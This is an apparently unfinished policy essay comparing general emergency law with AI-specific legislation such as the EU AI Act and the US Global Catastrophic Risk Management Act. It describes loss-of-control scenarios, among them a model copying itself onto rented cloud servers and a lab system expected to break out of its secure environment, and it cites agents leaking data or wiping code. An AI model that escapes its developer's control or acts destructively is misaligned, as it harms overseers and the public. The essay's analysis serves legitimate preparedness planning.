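# Governing advanced AI through general catastrophic-risk law or through AI-specific legislation

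## What general emergency law and AI-specific law each try to do

Governments have two main kinds of law for dealing with catastrophes that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. General catastrophic-risk law covers planning for or responding to any severe hazard, whatever its cause. It includes the emergency-preparedness and civil-contingency statutes that officials already use for floods, epidemics and blackouts. AI-specific legislation sets requirements for AI models or systems, or for those who develop or deploy them. These catastrophes include a biological attack by someone who got expert help from an AI model, large cyberattacks, and an AI system that its developer can no longer control.

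### What sets each kind of law in motion

The scale of the harm triggers general law. The technology, or the firm that builds it, triggers AI-specific law.

The UK's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* is an example of general emergency law. As enacted, it defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment. Damage to welfare can mean deaths, illness, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption to money, food, water, energy, communications, transport or health services. The definition doesn't mention AI, but it would cover a regional blackout caused by a malfunctioning AI system, just as it would cover one caused by a storm. The cause does matter in some cases, because a separate part of the definition deals with war and terrorism. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial loss, so somebody has to judge what counts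 as "serious" at the time.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, instead regulates companies because of what they build, even if their models have never hurt anyone. Its core requirement, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, is that every large developer of frontier AI must publish and follow a framework for managing the catastrophic risks of its models. The law does define catastrophic risk in terms of harm, and Zhang and colleagues regard its definition as consistent with their own threshold of dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

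Laws written for a particular kind of machine are much older than AI. Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, cites Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required each vehicle to have at least three attendants, one of them walking ahead with a red flag, and limited its speed to 4 miles an hour (2 in towns). Those duties applied to every journey, whether or not anything went wrong. After the Act ended, liability law, insurance and ordinary safety regulation governed cars instead.

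### Terms from emergency law

All-hazards planning means preparing one set of plans, agencies and powers for many kinds of disaster. For example, a council might use the same plan to shelter displaced people after a flood or a chemical fire. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Principles of emergency management* lists this approach among 11 nationally agreed principles.

General emergency law is attractive because nobody has to guess which disaster comes next, but in practice planners guess anyway. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the preparations did not account for how people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. In the United States, officials derived a national list of response capabilities from 15 planning scenarios,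 12 of which concerned terrorism.

Mengesha and colleagues ran a pilot study of how far general emergency plans would help in a crisis caused by AI. They compared a range of AI crisis scenarios with a list of government capabilities and judged whether a government could use each capability in time without special preparation. In biological and cyber scenarios, existing institutions could supply part of what was needed. They mostly could not in scenarios where AI escapes control or somebody uses it to concentrate power. The team assessed only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings of each, and treats its results as tentative. The pattern is still plausible, because health agencies have handled outbreaks before, while no agency has handled an AI that escaped control.

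Emergency powers temporarily give a government legal authority to issue orders that it could not issue in normal times. Under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, for example, ministers can make regulations that prohibit specified activities or requisition property, and those regulations lapse after 30 days at most. Ministers can make them only when an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, and the need for them is urgent.

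### Terms from AI law

A prevention duty is a legal obligation that applies before any harm has occurred. An example would be a rule requiring a company to test a model for its ability to help with biological weapons before releasing it. General law also imposes prevention duties, but usually on people who aren't creating the hazard. The UK Act requires listed responders, including local councils, to keep plans for preventing emergencies as well as for coping with them. A council can plan for a power grid failure, but it can't change how a company in another country trains a model.

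A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the newest of OpenAI's GPT models. Several laws identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

Loss of control, in the broad sense, occurs when an AI system acts outside the control of those responsible for it. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers before its developer has released it.

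Researchers disagree about how severe a failure must be to count as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a similar test, "no clear path to regaining control", and includes cases where people passively cede control as well as cases where systems actively undermine it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) chooses the narrow definition so that he can plan for catastrophes separately from lesser failures. That definition is sensible for crisis planning but would be a bad choice for a reporting law, because developers would not have to report until a report could no longer do much good.

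Experts also disagree about how likely any of this is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios and concludes that this justifies continuing to monitor the abilities that would make them possible. Regulators would have to pay for the monitoring out of budgets that also cover other risks.

### The four phases of an emergency

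Emergency managers commonly divide their work into prevention, preparedness, response and recovery. *Mitigation and the Emergency Management Cycle*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), lists "mitigation" instead of prevention, meaning building or rebuilding in ways that reduce a risk more permanently. Preparedness means developing plans and systems before an event and testing them in exercises. Response deals with the immediate effects, above all saving lives. Recovery is the long process of returning to normal, or to something sturdier than before.

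The phases overlap, since mitigation can happen at any point, including during rebuilding after a disaster. The number of phases also varies. FEMA training material has five areas, and the Australian Government's crisis framework has seven phases. China's Emergency Response Law has four phases but divides them differently, combining prevention with preparedness and making monitoring and early warning a separate phase.

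Typical laws of each kind cover the phases roughly as follows.

| Phase | Example with AI | General catastrophic-risk law | AI-specific legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release | Partly, through the plans of public bodies | Yes, through duties on developers |
| Preparedness | Agreeing in advance who may order a data centre offline | Yes | Partly, through developers' own plans |
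| Response | Cutting off a runaway system's computing power | Yes, through emergency powers | A little, mostly through incident reports |
| Recovery | Restoring damaged power or payment systems | Yes | Rarely |

Zhang and colleagues make a comparison with fire safety that fits the table. Building codes stop fires from starting or spreading, and fire escapes limit the losses once one starts. They focus mainly on measures like building codes, and argue that developers' safety frameworks belong in the first two phases of the Chinese scheme. Under these frameworks, a company decides beforehand which abilities would call for stronger safeguards, then tests its models for those abilities at set intervals.

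AI law addresses the response phase mainly through incident reporting, a duty to tell a public authority about specified failures or harms within a set time. California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Researchers have only recently begun to study what the authority should do next. Gruetzemacher finds that work on loss of control has focused almost exclusively on prevention and alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), with very little on the hours after a system has escaped.

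### Three questions that people confuse

A country can include AI in the government's risk assessment, impose legal duties on developers, or authorize an official to give orders in a crisis, and it can do any one of these without the other two.

Risk assessments tell officials what to plan for. In the UK, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the national register treats AI as a chronic driver of other problems rather than an acute risk that could cause an emergency by itself. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, or with an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, so it is poorly suited to a hazard whose timing and probability nobody can estimate well. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 goes further, listing AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In the United States, Wasil,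 Smith and colleagues (2024) noted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the National Preparedness Report did not include AI-related risk. Being on any of these lists may change what a ministry rehearses, but it does not by itself oblige a company to do anything.

Developers' legal duties come from legislation or regulation, though voluntary commitments are easily mistaken for them. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and leading developers elsewhere have published "if-then commitments" to strengthen safeguards if a model reaches some dangerous ability. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the thresholds differ a good deal between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably check whether a model has crossed one. A company can also rewrite its own commitments, while it would have to persuade a legislature to escape a statutory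 duty.

Under a reporting duty, an official would learn that a model had copied itself onto rented cloud computers, but she could order the cloud provider to cut it off only if another provision gave her that power. Mengesha and colleagues use this case to set out what a government would need to know that same day: who would detect the escape, which agency would be in charge, whom it should consult, and what legal powers would let it get access to the provider or compel a shutdown.

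Including AI in a national emergency plan does not mean that developers must test their models or that anyone in government could switch one off.

### How AI came to sit beside pandemics and nuclear war

General emergency statutes came first, and their drafters were not thinking about AI. China built its emergency-management system from the early 2000s, and the UK's Act dates from November 2004. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, which would put binding duties on AI providers. In 2022, the United States adopted the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which covers assessing and planning for catastrophic risks in general. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

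On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but leaders from Meta did not. Critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, objected to the focus on AI systems as independent agents, particularly when it came from people who had put billions of dollars into building them.

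The comparison placed AI among the hazards that emergency planners already worry about. It is compatible with either general or AI-specific law, although people sometimes read it as support for treating AI under emergency law. Governments address pandemics through both general emergency plans and rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, asked in the same release for guardrails and new institutions.

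### Alongside AI legislation, or in place of it

Many advocates of emergency preparedness want it alongside AI legislation, and fewer want it as a replacement. Wasil and colleagues wrote that emergency preparedness "could complement existing efforts", which at the time meant model evaluations, voluntary standards and a proposed licensing scheme. They recommend placing government auditors inside AI companies, modeled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Auditors can get in only if the company agrees or the law compels it, so such a plan may well need AI-specific legislation. Mengesha and colleagues, who write about crisis response, also want states to verify and enforce developers' commitments, because they expect commercial rivalry to weaken voluntary restraint. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make safety frameworks mandatory and fit them into the existing emergency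 system.

Gruetzemacher comes closest to preferring the general route. He argues that building resilience, such as by hardening power grids and securing food supplies, is politically easier than slowing AI development, and that governments can start now. But he is arguing about what to do first, and does not propose resilience as a substitute for rules on developers.

Opposition to a single, comprehensive AI law shouldn't count as support for emergency law. Park criticises the EU's AI Act for applying uniform requirements to AI systems with quite different problems. He would instead fit the rules to each use, with requirements such as safety for autonomous machines, and fairness and explanation for systems that allocate jobs or credit. Developers and deployers would still have duties under his scheme, well before any emergency.

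## The case for governing AI through general catastrophic-risk law

Supporters of the general approach argue that the cause of a disaster often makes little difference to the help people need. A hospital without electricity needs generators and fuel, whether a storm, a saboteur or a faulty algorithm cut off the supply. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how AI could lead to such a blackout. Grid operators might use AI to forecast demand, and attackers might then send households fake discount offers that push their consumption into peak hours.

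An engineered epidemic would likewise call for many of the same doctors, laboratories and vaccines as a natural one. Willis and colleagues also point out that someone who knows how to make a chemical or biological weapon still has to physically produce it. Controls on laboratories and dangerous materials would therefore hinder an attacker no matter which AI model had helped, if any.

Proponents of this approach see AI as an amplifier of other dangers. Unlike an asteroid or a pandemic, AI has no physical effect of its own, and does harm through weapons, pathogens, markets and power grids that already exist. If that is right, a country that prepares well for pandemics and blackouts has already done a good part of its preparation for AI.

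The reasoning is weaker for loss of control, where emergency staff have to deal with the cause as well as the damage. Engineers can repair the grid once a storm has passed, but an AI system that is still copying itself between data centres might undo their repairs.

General law also has practical attractions. The agencies exist, and their staff already run exercises together. Wasil and colleagues point to the federal government's experience with terrorism, military conflict and pandemics. They also point to the White House office for pandemic preparedness, whose job is to detect biological threats, make sure agencies have plans, and keep the president informed. A new AI regulator would need years to build comparable working relationships with hospitals, police forces and power companies.

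General catastrophic-risk law also doesn't require a legislature to define AI. Willis and colleagues found little agreement among experts about what the term covers, and settled on a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The choice of definition matters more in a statute than in a research study, because it determines which companies must comply. A definition based on today's training methods may also miss future systems.

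### Preparing for accidents without slowing development

Rules for developers can delay products, which worries legislators who think their country is in a race. Emergency planning does not cause this delay. Jackson (2026) argues in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience could even help a country win.

Jackson expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI. He takes the idea from Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and have little slack between them. An operator can't foresee every combination of failures, and has little time to understand one before it spreads. Companies are now adding AI agents, which act without waiting for a person, to such systems. Jackson cites cases in which agents leaked sensitive information or wiped a company's code. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of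 firms already using AI, only one in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

Jackson concludes that countries should compare the benefits of AI after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that starts later could benefit more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one country gains 100 units a year from AI but loses 40 to accidents, while another starts two years later, also gains 100 a year and loses only 20. The second country's total net benefit equals the first's eight years after the first country started, and is larger from then on.

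His paper is more about deployment than development. He thinks individuals, firms, infrastructure operators and local governments can all build resilience, and he draws on civil defence and the terrorism-preparedness programmes that followed the September 2001 attacks. A general emergency system already works with most of these groups, so his argument suits general law better than it suits a law about training models.

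But it applies mainly to moderate harms. Jackson refers to plausible incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more, all of which he places well below a national or global catastrophe. He puts human extinction at the far end of his range of outcomes, where cost-benefit analysis no longer helps with decisions. He also sets aside the question of who bears the costs. That question matters for law because a developer has little reason to spend money on resilience if it profits from a model while strangers pay for its accidents.

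### Borrowing the methods of emergency planners

Wasil and colleagues, who want preparedness to complement other AI policy, note that counter-terrorism and pandemic planners prepare for threats without knowing their form or timing. They do the same for AI by writing plausible scenarios, asking how the government would detect and respond to each threat, and listing the gaps. They don't estimate how likely the scenarios are. They think a plausible threat to national security is enough to justify a plan, and that scientists may not agree about the danger until an emergency is very close.

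In their loss-of-control scenario, a company's AI system makes the company's AI research two to three times faster. Early estimates for the next system suggest a tenfold speed-up. Safety staff fear this next system will soon be able to break out of its secure environment and copy itself to a remote data centre. The company uses the system internally anyway, because its leaders fear a less careful competitor will get ahead. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to tell, or whether anyone there would take them seriously.

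Several of the ten recommendations address this kind of gap. Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline staffed by people who would understand such a call, an AI emergency response unit, regular drills, and plans with defined triggers. A government could carry out seven of the ten by reorganising itself and talking to its allies. The other three involve the companies directly, through interviews with their staff, auditors on their premises, and protection for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

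Even the seven are mostly specific to AI. Someone trained to handle calls about floods would not know what to ask an engineer worried about AI. The proposal therefore supports using emergency planners' methods more than it supports keeping AI within a single plan for all hazards.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act comes close to the pure general approach. Congress passed it in December 2022 as part of the annual defence authorization law. JorgeTorresC, Sevilla and colleagues (2023), in *Global catastrophic risks law approved in the United States*, welcomed it as a significant step forward and the first time a nation had undertaken a detailed analysis of global catastrophic risks.

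The definitions, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, set a very high bar for "global catastrophic risk", which means the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Existential risk means the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. "Catastrophic incident" has a lower bar and covers any natural or man-made disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage, evacuation or disruption in an area. None of these definitions sets a threshold in deaths or dollars. The assessment required by the Act covers threats to civilization, while the response plan also covers disasters in a single region.

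Congress gave examples of the threats it had in mind: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and intentional or accidental threats from the use and development of emerging technologies. AI falls only under the last of these. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), mentions AI as a technology that people might abuse. It doesn't discuss systems escaping control, but the word "accidental" in the Act is broad enough to include that.

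The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA must coordinate the assessment with a list of senior officials. The list includes the national security adviser, the Commerce Department's under secretary for standards and technology, and officials from the geological survey and the space agency. The Senate committee's version would have created a formal interagency committee under the president that included the Director of National Intelligence and the chair of the Federal Reserve. Neither is on the final list, although the Secretary may add other officials.

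The first report to Congress was due by 23 December 2023, and the U.S. Code requires another only every ten years. Each report must estimate the risks over the next 30 years, indicate whether they are likely to rise or fall over the next ten, and list even very unlikely threats. The Secretary must also explain what limits the assessment and recommend any legislation that would improve it.

Officials must then write a response strategy and attach it to each of the federal government's interagency operational plans. The strategy must cover people's basic needs, which the Act lists as food, water, shelter, basic communications, sanitation and health services, and public safety. The U.S. Code requires planners to assume that infrastructure is down in several sectors, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces can't help much because they are fighting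 a war or because of the catastrophe itself.

These assumptions don't depend on the cause of a catastrophe, so they put the all-hazards idea into practice. A strategy designed for them would help as much after an AI-assisted cyberattack on the grid as after a supervolcano. But none of them describes a threat that is still active and adapting to the response.

FEMA must lead a national exercise to test the strategy within one year after it is added to the plans, and the Secretary must report the results to Congress within a year after that. The Act sets no deadline for adding the strategy, so an administration that delayed writing it would also delay the exercise.

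The Act imposes no duties on AI companies, such as testing models, reporting incidents or sharing information with the officials doing the assessment. The only new authority it gives the Secretary is to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. The Congressional Budget Office found no private-sector mandates in the bill that left the Senate committee, and the committee expected it to have no regulatory impact. However, the Secretary must recommend to Congress any additional powers that agencies would need to carry out the strategy, so the Act could lead to stronger law.

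### What the first assessment found about AI

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA asked RAND for the assessment, which appeared in 2024. Willis and colleagues compared six hazards by searching research databases and reviewing unclassified studies, without building new models. For each hazard, they summarized the likelihood, the consequences, the quality of the evidence and ways to reduce the risk.

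| Hazard | Likelihood, according to Willis and colleagues | Measures for response and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | "Not applicable" |
| Asteroid or comet | City-sized devastation about every 100 years; global devastation about every 10 million | Evacuation, coordinated planetary defence |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Shared observations and warnings |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Food and medical stockpiles, continuity of government |
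| Severe climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Larger versions of existing measures |
| Severe pandemic | Natural pandemics will increase; little evidence on engineered ones | Faster medical countermeasures, disaster recovery |

Geologists can use past eruptions to estimate the annual probability of a supervolcanic eruption at 6.7 in 100,000, or about 0.2 percent over the Act's 30-year period. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for AI. Willis and colleagues use "deeply uncertain" to mean that experts don't know, or can't agree on, how the main causes interact, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. They found little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe or rigorous modeling of it.

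Lacking evidence, Willis and colleagues turned to surveys, which they treated as a measure of researchers' opinions. In 2022, the median answer among 559 machine learning researchers was a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would in the long run be extremely bad for humanity, for example by causing extinction. The median was also 5 percent when the same question was asked in 2016, and 2 percent for a similar question in 2019. Willis and colleagues were more sceptical themselves. They expected AI risks to grow over the next decade but saw no compelling evidence that AI could take power from humanity within 30 years.

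The entry for response and recovery is a problem for supporters of the general approach. Willis and colleagues wrote "not applicable" because it was too uncertain how an AI catastrophe might unfold and what its outcomes would be. They also listed nothing that would reduce the severity of its effects. The measures they found include developing safe systems, pausing development until safety protocols exist, monitoring AI after deployment, and keeping the ability to modify a system or return to an earlier version. Most of these would fall to developers and the firms that use their products. The leading US assessment under a general catastrophic-risk law therefore recommends measures that a government would probably need AI-specific law to enforce.

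However, "Not applicable" is too strong. If AI amplifies pandemics and nuclear war, the stockpiles and medical countermeasures in the other rows of the table would be useful in a catastrophe that AI had made worse. Mengesha and colleagues' tentative findings also support this, at least for biological and cyber crises.

Opinion has moved since 2024. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks between 2025 and 2030. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophic outcomes. These estimates are still opinions, and they aren't directly comparable with the older surveys, which asked about AI's long-run effect on humanity. But officials deciding how much to spend on AI preparedness would want to know about them, and the Act does not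 require a new assessment until December 2033.

RAND researchers Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 US experts in AI technology and policy for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* because it was still uncertain how effective the available legal and policy measures were. That uncertainty affects AI legislation as well as emergency planning, and it gives legislators some reason to begin with preparations that would be useful anyway.

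### The British system

The UK has no equivalent of the American Act. Central government assesses national risks as a matter of administrative practice, and the main statutory planning duties fall on local bodies.

Officials compile the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified, and publish a version of it as the National Risk Register. For each risk they write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version that could plausibly happen, excluding highly unlikely variations. They judge how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Planners can then work out roughly how many hospital beds or generators they would need. The method suits a hazard with a known mechanism, such as a coastal flood. Officials would struggle to say which variations were too unlikely to include for an AI system that might behave in ways nobody has seen.

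The register classifies AI as a chronic driver of other problems, much as RAND views it as an amplifier. In practice, both views lead planners to deal with AI indirectly, through hazards such as cyberattacks and disease. The register's classification does not oblige anyone to prepare for a developer reporting that a model has escaped.

Part 1 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 turns national planning into local duties. Councils, police forces, fire services and certain health bodies must assess the risk of emergencies, maintain plans, keep their own services running and warn the public. Councils must also advise businesses on how to continue operating in an emergency. A second group, which includes electricity, water, telephone and transport companies, has lighter duties to cooperate and share information.

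AI developers were in neither group when Parliament passed the Act. Ministers can amend the lists by order, so the British system is more adaptable than its age suggests. But the lighter duties would only bring a developer into local planning and would not require it to test a model before release.

### Slow reviews and unfamiliar hazards

Critics of the general approach say its reviews are too slow for AI, and ten years is certainly too long between assessments of a technology that changes every few months. Supporters can reply that the Act requires a review at least every ten years and doesn't prevent the Secretary from reporting sooner. They can add that plans based on consequences go out of date slowly, because people will still need water in 2033 whatever AI systems can do by then.

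The reply works for food and shelter but not for detection. Officials who have to recognise an AI emergency need to know what current models can do, and an old assessment could mislead them. For example, the 2024 study gives a reassuring assessment of loss of control over the next 30 years. Somebody deciding in 2026 whether to fund a response team should check that assessment against newer evidence before relying on it.

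The British experience with Covid-19 is the hardest test of the claim that general preparation carries over to unexpected hazards. The UK had a pandemic at the top of its risk register, a national strategy and a record of exercises. One of them, Exercise Cygnus in 2016, had shown that the country was not ready for the extreme demands of a severe influenza pandemic. Covid-19 was caused by a different respiratory virus, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that its civil contingency system had failed the public.

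Plans for influenza worked poorly against a coronavirus, which gives little confidence that plans for storms and epidemics would work against a runaway AI system.

A supporter of general law can argue from the same events that officials had planned too narrowly, for one disease with one pattern of spread, and that a truly general plan would have served them better. The inquiry's recommendation that officials consider a wider range of scenarios, instead of relying on a single reasonable worst case, partly supports this view. A House of Lords committee had earlier reached a related conclusion in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). It found the government's system too centralised and opaque. It wanted the government to put more effort into resilience against whatever might happen and less into predicting particular disasters, and it proposed a new office under a chief risk officer to lead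 the work.

Both readings have some merit, but the second is hard to carry out. Emergency planners have limited time and money, and they spend them on hazards they can picture. A wider range of scenarios would help with AI only if someone who understands AI wrote some of them, which is close to what Wasil and colleagues recommend.

Reviews of the 2004 Act also judged the same system differently. In 2022, two years into the pandemic, the government's own review concluded that the Act was still achieving its objectives. The inquiry gave its verdict two years later. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the objectives in Part 1 are mainly about local bodies having plans and working together, and a council can meet them even when the national plan is for the wrong disease.

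### Assessment without enforceable duties

General law's most serious weakness as a substitute for AI legislation is that it places no duties on developers. Even if assessments under the American Act improved, a company could still build a dangerous model without telling anyone, and the officials responsible for assessing catastrophic risk could not make it answer questions.

Most supporters would accept this, because they are not offering general law as a substitute for rules on developers. They reply that general law is quick to pass and hard to oppose because it puts no duties on companies. The Senate committee, for example, approved its bill by voice vote. Preparation also covers cases that developer rules can't reach, such as an attack using a model from a country with no such rules, or a failure that no test had predicted.

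The reply is persuasive but incomplete. A government without an AI law can still build up food stocks and hospital capacity, but officials could spend years preparing for the effects of a model that its developer would have fixed if anyone had had the authority to require it.

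## The case for legislation aimed at AI, as in the EU AI Act

Supporters of AI-specific legislation want someone to have the authority to make a developer fix a dangerous model before releasing it. They point out that developers know much more about their models than governments do. A company's staff know what a model did in testing and how well its weights are protected, while officials know only what the company has told them.

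The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the months before the EU could compel companies to cooperate, when officials could examine only what each company chose to show them. OpenAI offered the European Commission, the EU's executive body, access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission also met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model that had set off a debate about AI and hacking, but had not gained access to it.

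Some harms are also impossible to undo. If a company publishes a model's weights and someone later finds that the model can help design a pathogen, the company can't recall the copies already downloaded. Courts can order compensation after an accident, but a company can cause more damage than it could pay for, and the prospect of a lawsuit then gives it too little reason to be careful.

Emergency planners can stockpile vaccines, but only a model's developer can test it, add safeguards or delay its release. Competition discourages developers from taking these steps. According to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, sees a clear danger that companies under pressure will release products they haven't tested enough. A legal duty also applies to a company's competitors, so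 the company loses less by being careful.

The argument about knowledge creates a difficulty for its supporters, because a regulator who knows less than the developer will struggle to judge whether the developer's tests were any good. Besides imposing duties on developers, such a law therefore needs to give the regulator inspection powers and expert staff. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, tries to provide both.

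### Rules for uses and rules for models

The Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained core, and a system is a product built on it, such as a tool for ranking job applicants. One model can be used in thousands of systems.

The Act's rules for an AI system depend mainly on what people use it for. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. It allows "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and medical devices, if their providers meet requirements for risk management, data quality and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfake generators face lighter rules, mainly a requirement to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act places almost no obligations on most other systems, such as spam filters.

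The Commission's original 2021 proposal went no further than these tiers. Legislators added a category for general-purpose models during the negotiations, as Ebers (2024) notes in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. ChatGPT made a gap in the tiers obvious, because a model that can write poetry, computer code and laboratory instructions has no single use for a regulator to classify.

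The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can integrate into their own products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, a model that generates text, images or video usually qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. Smaller variants also count if the larger model they came from met that threshold, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

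Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used in training. These duties do little about catastrophes. A second set of duties addresses them, but applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the dangers concerned, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

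### What the Act means by systemic risk

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models. The definition sets no minimum level of death or damage, so it could cover mass manipulation that kills nobody as well as an engineered epidemic.

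"High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a model enters the category if technical evaluation establishes that it has such capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative computation.

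Developers usually estimate training computation by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens in its training data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is an approximation. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

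Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The result is below the threshold. If the developer uses 17 trillion tokens instead, the result is above it:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP

The threshold falls at about 16.7 trillion tokens. A model trained on slightly fewer tokens and one trained on slightly more would probably behave almost identically, but the Act presumes that only the second has high-impact capabilities. Because the Act counts cumulative computation, a developer who stopped at 15 trillion tokens could still cross the threshold by training the same model further.

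### Why computation is an imperfect guide to danger

The amount of computation used to train a model is only loosely related to what the model can do. Ebers, a professor of IT law, points out that risk also depends on a model's architecture, the quality of its training and the context in which people use it, and that models trained with less computation can outperform larger ones. One example is V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results comparable with those of leading American models.

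A company can also improve a finished model by connecting it to other software or giving it longer to work on each answer, neither of which adds to the total computation used in training. Conversely, a developer could waste a great deal of computation on poor data and produce a harmless model.

Ebers also argues that politics determined the figure. He writes that France and Germany lobbied successfully to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the threshold. That is a fair criticism of how legislators chose 10^25, though any other number would also have been somewhat arbitrary.

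Training computation is useful as a threshold because a developer can calculate it in advance. Large training runs take considerable planning, so the Act's recitals conclude that providers should know before they finish a model that it will cross the threshold, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, so a rule that relied only on such tests would not apply while the developer was deciding how to secure the weights and what to check for.

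The Act therefore uses the threshold as a first filter, and the Commission can correct it in both directions. It can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria include the model's size, the quality of its data, its benchmark results, the kinds of input and output it handles, and how many businesses and individuals use it. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model's actual capabilities do not create a systemic risk. It is sensible that the provider has to make this case, because it holds the evidence.

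### What the developer must do

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets, or will meet, the test for high-impact capabilities. A developer planning the 17-trillion-token run above could therefore have to notify the Commission before training finished.

It then has four main duties under Article 55:

- Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do dangerous things.
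- Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development as well as its release and use.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, so that, for example, thieves can't copy the weights.
- Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, without undue delay, although, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out, the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

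These duties are broad. The Act does not list the tests a developer must run or set a limit on how much risk may remain. Detailed rules would go out of date quickly, but with general ones a company and a regulator can disagree about whether the company has complied.

### The Code of Practice

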